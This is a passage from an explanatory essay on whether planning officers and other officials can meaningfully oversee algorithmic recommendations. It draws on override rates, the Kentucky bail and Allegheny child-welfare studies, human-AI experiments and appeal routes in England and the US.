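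These numbers give two different override rates. 33% of defendants stayed in jail despite a recommendation of release, but the median judge's orders departed from the recommendation 63% of the time. Much of the gap consists of people whom the judge ordered to pay and who found the money, so they were released, but not on the recommended terms.

Many planning decisions depart only partly from the tool's output. An officer may follow a recommendation to approve an extension but add a condition that the side window must have obscured glass. If the tool recommends refusal, she may persuade the applicant to reduce the extension by a metre and then approve it, so the approved design is not the one the tool assessed. A council has to decide in advance which of these cases count as departures, because choosing afterwards would let it report almost any rate it wanted.

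The override rate can also change over time. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the Kentucky law at first changed how judges set bail, but that the changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. A planning trial of a few months could measure the rate while officers are still suspicious of a new tool or excited about it.

Judges may often reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. The economist Alex Albright tested for this influence in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024). Judges already saw risk scores before June 2011, when the recommendations were added. She compared the change in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a lenient recommendation that month, with the change for high-risk defendants, who did not. She also compared defendants just either side of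 the line between moderate and high risk, where someone with 13 points now received a recommendation for release and someone with 14 did not, although they were nearly identical on paper.

Albright found that the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 50%, so it changed many outcomes even though judges often overrode it. An override rate measures how often judges reject the output. It does not show how many of the remaining decisions the output changed, because judges would have made the same decision without it in some of those cases.

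Her explanation is that the recommendation gave judges "cover". A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime faces less blame if the official advice was to release him. Planning officers may feel something similar. An officer who approves a bulky extension and then hears from an angry neighbour can defend herself by pointing to the tool's recommendation, unless she overrode it. This would push her to follow the tool even when she believes her own judgement is better.

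Albright found that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same level of risk. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges interpreted "moderate risk" to mean low risk for a white defendant and higher risk for a Black one. A council could look for similar patterns by comparing overrides across wards, or between homeowners who hired an agent and those who drew their own plans. An agent could win overrides by telephoning the officer to dispute a draft refusal, which other applicants may not know they can do.

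Kentucky has since removed judges from some decisions. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a program that automatically released people without bail if they were arrested for low-level offences. The program cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43%. The share who failed to appear in court rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The program is closer to Edmonton's house permits than to PlanAssist, because the authority settles a whole class of simple cases by rule instead of relying on an official to follow advice.

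Kentucky's judges are elected and used to making their own decisions in public, so they resemble councillors on a planning committee more than officers with delegated powers. Officers have a manager, a queue of cases and a performance target, so their override rate will probably be closer to the Polish counsellors' rate than to the judges', however good or bad the tool is.

### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

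None of these records shows whether officials overrode the right cases. The best field evidence on that question comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, and exists because of a software fault.

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect to the county, a call screener decides whether to open an investigation. Since 2016 the screener has seen a score from 1 to 20 that uses the family's records to estimate the risk to the child. For the highest scores, investigation was the default, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

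For a time the system calculated some of its inputs incorrectly, so screeners were shown some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what screeners had seen and done. The screeners had changed their behaviour when the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

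Nobody planted these errors or told staff to look for them, so the finding is stronger evidence than a rate of agreement. But "wrong" here means only that the program miscalculated the score, and a correctly calculated score may still misjudge a child's risk. Screeners were less likely to follow miscalculated scores than correctly calculated ones, but this difference does not show that they caught most of the faulty scores.

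Screeners could notice that a score looked wrong because they had evidence of their own. They had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history, so a low score on an alarming call could prompt them to check again. Planning officers are in the same position if they have studied the drawings. A reported depth of five metres will look odd to an officer who has just measured three. The Allegheny result therefore supports having officers take their own measurements before they see the draft, but it gives less reason to expect that they would notice omissions.

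Cheng and colleagues, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), examined four years of the county's decisions and interviewed the staff. With the screeners' decisions, the disparity in investigation rates between reports about Black and white children was 9%, compared with the 20% it would have been if the algorithm alone had decided. Staff said they looked at the family's whole situation and allowed for what the score could not take into account. The effect of their decisions on accuracy was less clear and depended on how the researchers measured it.

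When officials in Kentucky departed from the advice, they treated Black defendants more harshly, while departures in Allegheny County narrowed a racial gap. Both groups were using the discretion that reviewers are supposed to have. Whether more or fewer overrides would be better depends on which cases officials would change.

The tool has remained controversial, and the Associated Press reported in January 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining whether it discriminated against families with disabilities. Predicting harm to a child is also a very different task from checking the height of a garage. The screeners worked in a small specialist team with supervisors nearby, and a planner working alone through forty householder applications may be less alert than they were.

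### How often people in planning reject each other's advice

Before a council decides that an override rate of 2% or 5% is too low, it should know how often councillors or senior officers reject human planners' recommendations. If they rarely do, a low override rate for software is not necessarily a sign of automation bias.

England has no national count of how often councillors depart from officers' advice. The official statistics record who decided each application but not what the case officer recommended. Committees made under 4% of decisions in January to March 2026, so even if councillors had rejected every recommendation put to them, they would have departed from officers' advice in under 4% of all decisions. If they rejected one in ten, the figure would be about 0.4%, which is lower than the Polish rate.

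The other 96% of decisions are harder to assess. A senior officer who disagrees with a junior colleague's report usually sends it back or discusses it with the colleague, and the public file contains only the version they agreed on, with no record of the disagreement. A software log of every changed draft would make planners look more independent of the tool than of each other, only because nobody has logged their conversations.

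Departures from staff recommendations are also hard to measure at American zoning boards. Each city or county keeps its own records, no national body collects them, and staff in some places do not make recommendations. A board's approval rate does not show how often it departs from staff advice, because a board that grants nine variances in ten may be ignoring its staff or agreeing with them every time.

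Appeals provide better evidence on what happens after councillors go against advice. The planning consultancy Lichfields, in *Refused for good reason?* (2018), looked at appeals in 2017 over English schemes of 50 or more homes. Developers won about 65% of appeals where councillors had refused a scheme that officers wanted to approve, and about 40% where officers had also recommended refusal.

This suggests that many of the councillors' overrides were weak. Lichfields' figure is closer to the share of overrides that were mistaken than to the wrongful override rate, which divides mistaken overrides by all correct recommendations, including the great majority that councillors accepted. In the worked example, the share of overrides that were mistaken was 83% for Officer A (50 of 60) and 11% for Officer B (5 of 45). Lichfields' figure covers only refusals that developers chose to appeal, presumably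 the ones they thought they could win. It leaves out mistaken approvals against advice, because neighbours have no right to appeal those to an inspector. Lichfields also advises developers, who have an interest in showing that committees get things wrong.

In recent years, inspectors in England have ruled for the applicant in about three in ten planning appeals of all types. Most refused applicants never appeal, so this rate is not the share of refusals that councils get wrong, though people often quote it that way. If 30 of every 100 refused applicants appealed and ten won, a third of appeals would succeed, but only a tenth of refusals would be reversed.

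An inspector can overturn a council's refusal even when the council made no mistake. The inspector may look at the same house, give more weight to the owner's need for space and less to the neighbour's light, and reach a different lawful answer. The appeal figures are therefore a rough guide to how often trained people disagree about contested cases, which makes them a useful comparison for software. If officers accepted 99% of a tool's recommendations to refuse, they would be agreeing with it far more often than inspectors agree with councils. Easy refusals that nobody appeals would explain part of the difference, but a head of planning would still have good reason to check some of the files.

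An overall override rate can hide how often officers reject recommended refusals, because most recommendations are approvals. For example, a council might receive 2,000 householder applications a year and use a tool that recommends refusing 180 of them, close to the national share. If officers reject 36 of those refusals and accept every other recommendation, they have overruled one in five recommended refusals, but their overall override rate is 1.8%.

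## Whether officials catch the tool's mistakes

A council can count the recommendations its officers reject, but the count does not show whether they rejected the mistaken ones. Experiments can test this more directly because the researchers usually know which advice is wrong. Most of these experiments involve hiring, policing or sorting images, so they are better evidence of how people treat automated advice than of how many bad measurements a planner would catch.

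### What a signature assumes

The usual argument for requiring an officer's signature is that she will stop the tool's mistakes before they affect anyone. This assumes that she can recognise an error, has the time and information to look for one, is free to act on what she finds, and improves the result by acting.

An officer can be fairly good at checking evidence, recognising errors and acting on them, and still leave most errors uncorrected. For example, a tool might make 1,000 recommendations in rule-bound cases and get 50 wrong. If the officer looks at the relevant evidence in 70% of those 50 cases, recognises the error in 60% of the cases she looks at, and acts on 90% of the errors she recognises, she corrects about 38% of the errors (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9), or 19 of the 50. If she also reverses 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, she adds 19 errors, and the total is still 50.

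Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if:

Share of outputs that are wrong × catch rate > share that are correct × wrongful override rate

This is harder to achieve with a better tool. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same officer would correct about four errors and introduce about 20. She would have to override the tool much more selectively, with fewer errors to learn from.

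*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who know the subject, from oversight experts, who have training in detecting AI failures. Planning officers are domain experts. An officer knows when an extension will darken the kitchen next door, but may not have learned what a language model tends to get wrong.

### Recognising an error

An officer can find a wrong depth by measuring the drawing. Language models also make mistakes about rules, and these can be harder to spot. In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 405 planning questions in Chinese and American versions. The most frequent failure was "regulatory hallucination", confidently stating a requirement that does not exist, often by blending rules from different places or periods. They warn that a reader without local expertise will struggle to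 detect it.

Local expertise may not always be enough to catch the tool's mistakes. England replaced its national planning policy in August 2026, and an officer who used the old version for years may find an outdated paragraph more familiar than the current one.

The benchmark is weak evidence of how often a tool like PlanAssist makes such mistakes. Of the 25 models, 22 were open-weight, mostly small, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the leading commercial systems would probably score higher. Their main example of a hallucination is also unconvincing, because it shows a very small model answering a true-or-false question wrongly rather than inventing a rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as the model behind PlanAssist, averaged 91% on the American questions and 47% on the Chinese ones. But it scored 41% on Chinese factual recall, where much smaller models scored above 90%,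 so the format of its answers may explain part of the gap. The benchmark did not cover English planning or test whether planners notice the errors.

People can also be too quick to believe a result that looks correct. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research on live facial recognition in London, where police judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were, even though they didn't have to follow the system. A summary of objections, like a face match, looks plausible whether or not it is right.

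A planning officer's existing beliefs affect which errors she questions. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers advice from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their intuitive professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust. An experienced planning officer may therefore catch a mistake that seems odd to her but miss one that fits her own wrong expectation. Since councils approve most householder applications, she will usually expect to approve them, and a mistaken recommendation to approve will seem normal.

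### Having the time and information to look

Whether a check is realistic depends largely on how much work it takes compared with doing the task from scratch. An officer can confirm a quotation from a policy in seconds, although finding the policy herself might have taken ten minutes. Checking a summary of objections saves no such time, because she has to read every letter to confirm that it is complete. Checking a judgement about a neighbour's loss of light doesn't save time either, because she has to weigh the case herself. A council that expects to save time on all three tasks has probably assumed that officers will not check the summary or the judgement.

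In 1983, the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than people, and then ask people to check the machine's work. Green uses her argument to explain why overseeing an algorithm can be harder than making the original decision. The argument applies well to crime predictions, which nobody can verify on the day, but less well to the depth of an extension, which the officer can measure from the drawing with a scale rule.

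Bainbridge, like the Municipal Association of Victoria, worried that people would lose skills they no longer practise. She pointed out that the work left to them also becomes harder. In planning, the tool would handle the ordinary rear extensions and leave officers with the difficult ones.

A finished draft also affects what the officer pays attention to. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one sees. If a draft says that an extension is "slightly harmful", the officer may ask whether "slightly" is right and never consider whether the extension is harmful at all. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight than other considerations, without realising it. A draft that begins with a breach of the four-metre limit could similarly make the breach seem more important than the neighbour's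 identical extension, even if it mentions both.

Officials miss the tool's omissions for a slightly different reason. When a system normally alerts people to problems, they come to treat the alert as their reason to look. An officer who once checked every site for protected trees may check only when the tool flags them. This saves time, but she can miss a protected tree when the tool's map is wrong.

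Heavy workloads make this worse. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, on which Green relies, found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. The problem affected experts as well as beginners, and training and instructions to verify the output did not eliminate it. If a council runs a trial in which officers review drafts without other tasks to do, it will probably overestimate how many errors they catch under a normal workload.

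### Being free to act on it

An officer may find an error and still sign the draft because rejecting it seems risky. Like Kentucky's judges, she has some protection from blame if she follows the tool's advice and it turns out to be wrong.

Following the tool does not reliably protect an official from blame. Green describes a man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology immediately blamed the investigators, and the police chief said the investigation had failed, not the facial recognition. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. If a planner signs a bad draft, her managers could likewise blame her and say the tool was only advisory. This risk should encourage her to check drafts carefully, but she may not think about it until something goes wrong.

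People sometimes readily depart from automated advice when they have nothing to lose at work. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. One group chose without help, another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done at adding numbers, or how much that applicant had repaid in a lending game.

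The professionals often did not follow the AI's grades. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

But participants in the experiment had no manager and no queue of cases. In interviews and workshops afterwards, 13 participants said their role at work was to represent their employer, and none expressed any willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI, and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. Planning officers have the same difficulty, because an applicant may appeal a wrong refusal, but an officer who approves an extension based on a wrong measurement may never learn of the mistake.

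### Whether acting improves the result

Gaudeul and colleagues calculated that most of the professionals would have earned significantly more if they had always followed either AI. The groups with AI advice earned no more than the group without it.

The result can be judged by discrimination as well as profit. Without AI help, the professionals tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this tendency, but the generic AI led them to discriminate against women, even though the researchers had warned participants that relying on it might lead to discrimination. The fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality. A standing warning on a planning officer's screen that the tool "may contain errors" is even less specific than the warning that failed to prevent discrimination here.

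Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust automated advice, rather than automation bias. This conclusion describes how often the professionals rejected the advice, but the advice still shifted their choices toward its own bias. An officer could likewise reject a third of a tool's recommendations and still be influenced by it in the other two-thirds of cases more than she realises.

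Seeing an algorithm make mistakes can cause algorithm aversion. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make mistakes. A planner who catches PlanAssist misreading a garage as a bedroom might ignore its next ten warnings, including a correct one about flooding.

The same person can show both aversion and over-reliance, because people accept advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in which participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction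 of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither pattern. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. That explanation is plausible but hard to test. The civil servants' result is more relevant to planning than the public's, and it gives some hope that officials who know how a tool has failed will treat it more carefully.

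A University of Washington experiment found much less resistance. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three of five job candidates in each of four trials. The first trial had no AI advice, and the later ones had neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice. When the advice favoured candidates of one race, participants did too in up to 90% of cases.

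The American result may differ from the European one because of the candidates. The four qualified candidates in the American study had equal credentials, so their files gave participants no reason to disagree with the AI. The European applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, and the professionals had views about all of these. If so, a recommendation will have most influence when a planning application is finely balanced, which is when the law most clearly calls for the officer's own judgement.

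*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper measures effect size with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary.

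| Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as text | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

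An effect of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than roughly 74% of people working alone, so AI advice usually helped. But on average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone.

In one experiment, an AI alone was 73% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate, so the people's changes made the AI's answers worse. In another experiment, on identifying birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

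An experienced planning officer is probably better than a language model at seeing that a proposed dormer would look wrong on a terrace, but worse at remembering every policy that mentions dormers. Her review should improve the report's assessment of appearance but might make its coverage of policy worse. The report also combines drafting, where the experiments point towards gains, with a choice between approval and refusal, where they found losses. A council could let the tool draft the site history but switch off its recommendation.

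These averages are a poor forecast for any particular tool. Real differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for 97.7% of the variation between the results. The experiments also predate the tools that now draft whole planning reports, and about 85% of the results concerned choices between fixed options.

### Trials of remedies

Explaining the AI's output is the most popular remedy, but the results have been disappointing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust even in wrong recommendations. Most of this research is about explanations of how a model reached its answer. A link is different because it lets the officer check the output against the source drawing herself.

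There is better support for asking people to commit to a view before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), whom Green cites, ran an experiment with 199 participants to test several ways of making people think first. These reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A council that chooses a tool by asking officers which screen they prefer might therefore reject the safer one. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the effect would last after an officer had completed the same step 500 times.

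The University of Washington researchers tried reminding people of their own biases. HCAMag reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link ideas such as race and status. The nearest equivalent in planning might be to show officers some of their own past mistakes, but a 13% drop gives little reason to expect much from it.

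Another approach is to decide beforehand which parts of a task the person and the AI will each do. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis tried this. Their average effect, compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, was +0.22, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Green also notes that governments already require written reasons or supervisor approval for overrides, but researchers still need to evaluate these measures.

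### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green thinks the problem lies in the policies as well as in the people who have to follow them. He examined 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by software, some stressed the official's discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement.

He argues that nominal human involvement can satisfy the restriction on solely automated decisions, and that officials who do have discretion often use it badly. He also complained that none of the policies defined "meaningful". The UK regulator's draft guidance now partly defines the term, but his more important objection still stands, because a reviewer with authority, training and all the relevant data can make the tool's recommendations worse.

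Green's second criticism is that oversight policies make flawed tools look safe. An authority that would never let an unreliable program decide by itself may buy it because a person will sign the results. The vendor can then advertise the tool's accuracy when it works and blame the person when it doesn't. Green cites Austria's public employment service, which praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision but called it a "second opinion" when criticized.

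He finds the same contradiction in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to use one that is not allowed to change any. Similarly, a council that defended a refusal by saying the tool's recommendation made no difference could be asked why it paid for the tool.

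Green would ban some uses of algorithms outright. Before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, he wants the agency to publish a written case that the tool is suitable, that it improves human decisions, and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would have to review and approve the case before the agency could start using the tool.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
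|---|---|---|
| Tool has not proved reliable | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| Tool has proved reliable | Mostly or only software | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |

Edmonton's check of typed measurements would belong at the bottom left of Green's table if the City published good audit results. PlanAssist's recommendations concern discretionary decisions, which under Green's table people alone would make until somebody publishes the tool's error rate. Green might accept a lower standard of proof for a loft conversion than for a prison sentence, because he says the proof required should depend on the stakes.

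### Replies to Green

Some of the evidence counts against Green's broadest claim, that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. As he acknowledges, the call screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow miscalculated scores. The Dutch civil servants showed no special deference to an algorithm. In the meta-analysis, people improved on the AI when they were better at the task than it was, as an experienced planner looking at a street may often be.

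Green's argument is most persuasive when the alternative to a reviewed tool is a good tool running alone. English law gives the decision to an officer, so a council is choosing between an officer with the tool and an officer without it. Vaccaro and colleagues say this comparison is important where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, and the +0.64 comes from it. Given that result, a tool could be worth having even if the officer's sign-off were a poor safeguard. But the result measures average performance, and a tool that improves the average could still introduce new kinds of mistake that affect a few applicants.

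Planning officers could be tested on altered copies of closed applications before the tool handles a live case. This makes it easier in planning than in child welfare to answer the practical objection that an agency cannot prove oversight works before anyone has used the tool. One well-designed test could serve many councils, although a department with half the staff of the one tested might not get the same result.

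Apart from any role in catching errors, a signature identifies someone who can explain the decision to the applicant and change it if the explanation is poor. Green argues that the leaders who chose the system should bear most of the responsibility, since the person at the end of the process has little control over it. The two positions are compatible if the officer is responsible for her judgement in the case and the head of planning is responsible for the tool's error rate.

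The Joint Research Centre's researchers reached a conclusion close to Green's but kept a role for the individual reviewer. They recommend moving from reliance on individuals to a wider system that also monitors outcomes and reviews overrides. The Commission's article on the experiment, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), also describes going beyond "only 'Human' checks".

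### Planners who need checking

Garry Miley, an architect and lecturer, argued in The Journal, an Irish news site, that planning would benefit from the reverse arrangement, with computers monitoring officials. Irish planning depends heavily on officials' judgement, and he thinks few of them are good enough for the system to work consistently. He would replace vague policies with precise ones, such as a seven-storey limit around St Stephen's Green in Dublin, and have AI apply them. People would still judge matters such as the design of an entrance.

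Miley offers no data, but his complaint is reasonable. When two officers would disagree about the same extension, whether an applicant gets the stricter officer is a matter of luck.

His proposal is less convincing on how to achieve consistency. He suggests training the AI on previous decisions, but those came from the inconsistent judgement he wants to correct. He would also have the AI separate relevant planning arguments in public submissions from attempts to generate controversy, but a planner might never see an objection that it misfiled. Most of the benefit in his Dublin example comes from writing down a height limit, which a planner could apply with a calculator.

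The order in which people hear these arguments may influence what they conclude. University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes research on discrimination in public-sector hiring, in which people viewed AI more favorably when they first thought about the limitations of human decisions. A vendor who opens a presentation with examples of erratic planners could therefore make a tool more attractive without giving any evidence of how well it works.

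An authority could take Miley's complaint seriously and still keep the officer's judgement independent. The officer would assess the application and draft a decision before the software compared it with the policies and with similar cases nearby. The comparison might show that she had refused a five-metre extension although the council had approved three similar ones on the same street. She would have to consider whether her case was different, but she would not have started from the software's answer.

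This arrangement saves the officer little time, which may be why governments have shown more interest in tools that write the first draft. An officer who knows that software will check her work may also check it less carefully herself, and take the lack of a warning to mean she was right.

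## Correcting a decision through appeals and courts

When an officer misses a mistake in the software's output, someone outside the planning department may still be able to correct the decision. In an appeal on the merits, a new decision-maker considers the proposal afresh. In judicial review, a court asks only whether the authority decided lawfully. In England, an applicant can use either route, but a neighbour who objects to an approval has no right of appeal.

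### Who can challenge a decision in England

Suppose a tool misreads a three-metre extension as five metres deep and recommends refusal, and the officer signs the refusal. The owner has 12 weeks to appeal to the Planning Inspectorate. An inspector then decides the application afresh, so the owner can show the error by pointing to the drawing, without having to prove that the officer did not read the tool's draft.

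In a householder appeal, the council normally relies on the officer report and the application file instead of writing a new case. The mistaken draft reaches the inspector as the council's evidence, so the owner should state exactly which figure is wrong. If she wins, she gets permission, but the inspector has no reason to find out how the mistake happened, and the tool may keep making it.

Suppose the tool misreads a five-metre extension as three metres, and the officer approves it. A neighbour who wants to challenge the permission must ask the High Court for judicial review within six weeks. The court can quash the permission, but the council then decides the application again and may lawfully approve the same extension. The court must normally refuse to quash the permission if the outcome is highly likely to have been much the same without the error. If the neighbour loses, special rules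 for environmental cases usually cap an individual's share of the other side's costs at £5,000, but she still has to pay her own lawyers.

A complaint to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman is free but cannot overturn a planning permission. In *Warwick District Council (20 001 079)* (2021), a woman complained about permission for a pair of cottages. The Ombudsman found fault in the council's process but no injustice, because it could not say the outcome would have been different without the fault. In *Wokingham Borough Council (25 009 796)*, it declined to investigate what the council considered minimal errors in an officer's report.

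### Appeals in a typical American state

Most American states still follow the outline of a model zoning law that the US Commerce Department published in the 1920s. The model law lets anyone "aggrieved" by a zoning official's decision appeal to the board of adjustment, which has all the official's powers. A neighbour who thinks software has approved a house that is too tall can therefore ask the board to measure it again, if she can show that the house affects her more than it affects the general public.

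After the board rules, either side can go to court, usually within a short period such as 30 days. The court normally works from the board's record and defers to the board's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. A neighbour may not learn of an automatic permit until construction starts, and states differ on whether her time to appeal runs from the day the permit was issued or the day she could have known about it.

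| Route | Who can use it | What the reviewer asks | Result of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| English planning appeal | Applicant | Should this proposal have permission? | The inspector makes a new decision |
| English judicial review | Applicant or affected neighbour | Did the council act lawfully? | The court quashes, and the council decides again |
| English ombudsman | Mostly neighbours | Did fault cause injustice? | A recommended remedy, but the permission stands |
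| American board appeal | Applicant or aggrieved neighbour | Did staff apply the code correctly? | The board replaces the decision |
| American court review | Applicant or aggrieved neighbour | Did the board follow the law, with enough evidence? | The court reverses the decision or sends it back |

### When an error in an English report matters

English judges test a planning officer's report to councillors by the standard in the Court of Appeal's *Mansell v Tonbridge and Malling Borough Council* (2017). Michael Mansell challenged permission to replace a barn and a bungalow with four houses, arguing unsuccessfully that the officer had misled councillors about what the owner could build anyway under permitted development rights. According to Estates Gazette's *Thurston Parish Council v Mid Suffolk District Council*, a later court applied the test by asking whether, on a fair reading of the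 whole report, the officer had materially misled councillors on a matter bearing on their decision, and whether the error had gone uncorrected before they decided. An error is material if the decision might have been different without it.

The test for whether a report was misleading assumes that one person writes it and others rely on it. This is still true when a case officer edits a software draft for a senior colleague to sign. If one officer both edits and signs the report, there is nobody else to mislead, so a court would ask whether she misunderstood the policy or ignored something the law required her to consider. It would not need to decide whether software can "mislead" anyone, because the error is in her own report.

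Suppose the local plan limits rear extensions to four metres, the draft quotes the limit as five, and the officer approves a five-metre extension as compliant. The neighbour has a strong case, because the misquotation hid a breach that the officer had to weigh. Her case is much weaker if the report adds that the extension would be acceptable even if it broke the policy, since the house next door already extends as far. If the draft quotes the policy correctly but gives the wrong paragraph number, she has no case.

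A court can quash a planning permission even if the correct figures appear somewhere in the officer's report. Local Government Lawyer's *Court quashes planning permission for care home over error in officer report* describes a 2018 case from York in which the officer had revised the figures for care home places in the area, but only in the section on flood risk. The judge could not conclude that councillors had used the revised figures when they considered the need for the home, and quashed the permission. A reviewer who corrects a draft written by software in only one place could easily leave the same inconsistency.

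Misquotation is a realistic risk. Burges Salmon's *Artificial Intelligence in Planning* describes a six-week housing ministry project in which AI answered sample questions about local plans. Between 43% and 76% of the answers were accurate, depending on the question. The project came before PlanAssist, so its figures are a poor guide to how often current tools misstate a policy.

Courts have also quashed permissions because of omissions in officers' reports. According to TLT's *Court flags misleading planning report*, an officer at Mid Sussex failed to list two development plan policies on building in the countryside. The council argued that the report had already dealt with their substance, but the court disagreed. Russell-Cooke's *Judicial review insights* explains that the missing policies were more onerous than those the officer cited. In a case from Reading, however, the High Court held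 that an officer need not set out every relevant national policy.

If software leaves out a constraint, a court's response probably depends on which constraint it is. If the draft overlooks a conservation area, the officer has probably also breached a separate legal duty to pay special attention to the area's character. It is harder to challenge the omission of an abandoned mine that no map layer records. The officer did not conceal anything she knew, so a challenger would have to argue that no reasonable authority would have decided without further enquiries. That argument is easier to make if the screen showed "no data" and the officer went ahead anyway.

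An applicant who appeals takes a risk if the software missed a restriction on the site, such as a conservation area, because the inspector may find it and dismiss the appeal for that reason.

### Findings in California

California courts look for reasoning that connects the evidence to the decision. In *Topanga Association for a Scenic Community v. County of Los Angeles* (1974), residents challenged a variance for a 93-unit mobile home park in a canyon zoned mainly for houses on large lots. State law allowed a variance only if special circumstances put the land at a disadvantage compared with nearby land. The planning commission's findings described the site and the merits of the park, but hardly compared the site with the land around it. The state Supreme Court set the variance aside, holding that findings must "bridge the analytic gap between the raw evidence and ultimate decision or order".

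A language model could easily draft findings like those that failed in *Topanga*, which were detailed and favourable but did not address the legal test. If a board adopted such a draft without noticing the gap, its decision would be open to the same challenge. A decision that relies on a misquoted ordinance is also vulnerable, because a finding that a house meets a 45-foot limit does not support the decision if the limit is 35 feet.

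A missing constraint is harder to spot from the findings alone. Californian challengers can also generally argue in court only points that somebody raised with the agency beforehand. If a neighbour mentioned the flood zone in a letter to the agency, challengers can argue that point even if the software's summary left it out. The *Topanga* rule does not help with rule-bound permits, because the authority makes no such findings for them. In those cases, the court decides whether the plans met the standards.

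### AERIUS and the duty to disclose

An outsider can check a quotation against the published plan but cannot check a calculation without knowing what went into it. The Council of State (Raad van State), the Netherlands' highest general administrative court, ruled on this problem in May 2017. The case concerned nature permits for farms, not zoning decisions, but the permits largely followed a software result.

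Nitrogen from livestock, traffic and industry settles on heaths and bogs and damages them. The Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017) records that 118 of the 162 protected Dutch Natura 2000 sites received too much nitrogen. The PAS, a national programme that began in July 2015, was based on an expected fall in nitrogen levels and shared out part of that reduction among new projects.

Applicants used the software package AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a project would deposit on each hectare of sensitive habitat. AERIUS then showed whether this fitted within the amount that the programme had already assessed. If it did, the province could grant the permit by referring to the calculation and the programme's own assessment, without separately assessing the project's nitrogen. AERIUS also deducted the nitrogen allowed under each permit from the amount still available.

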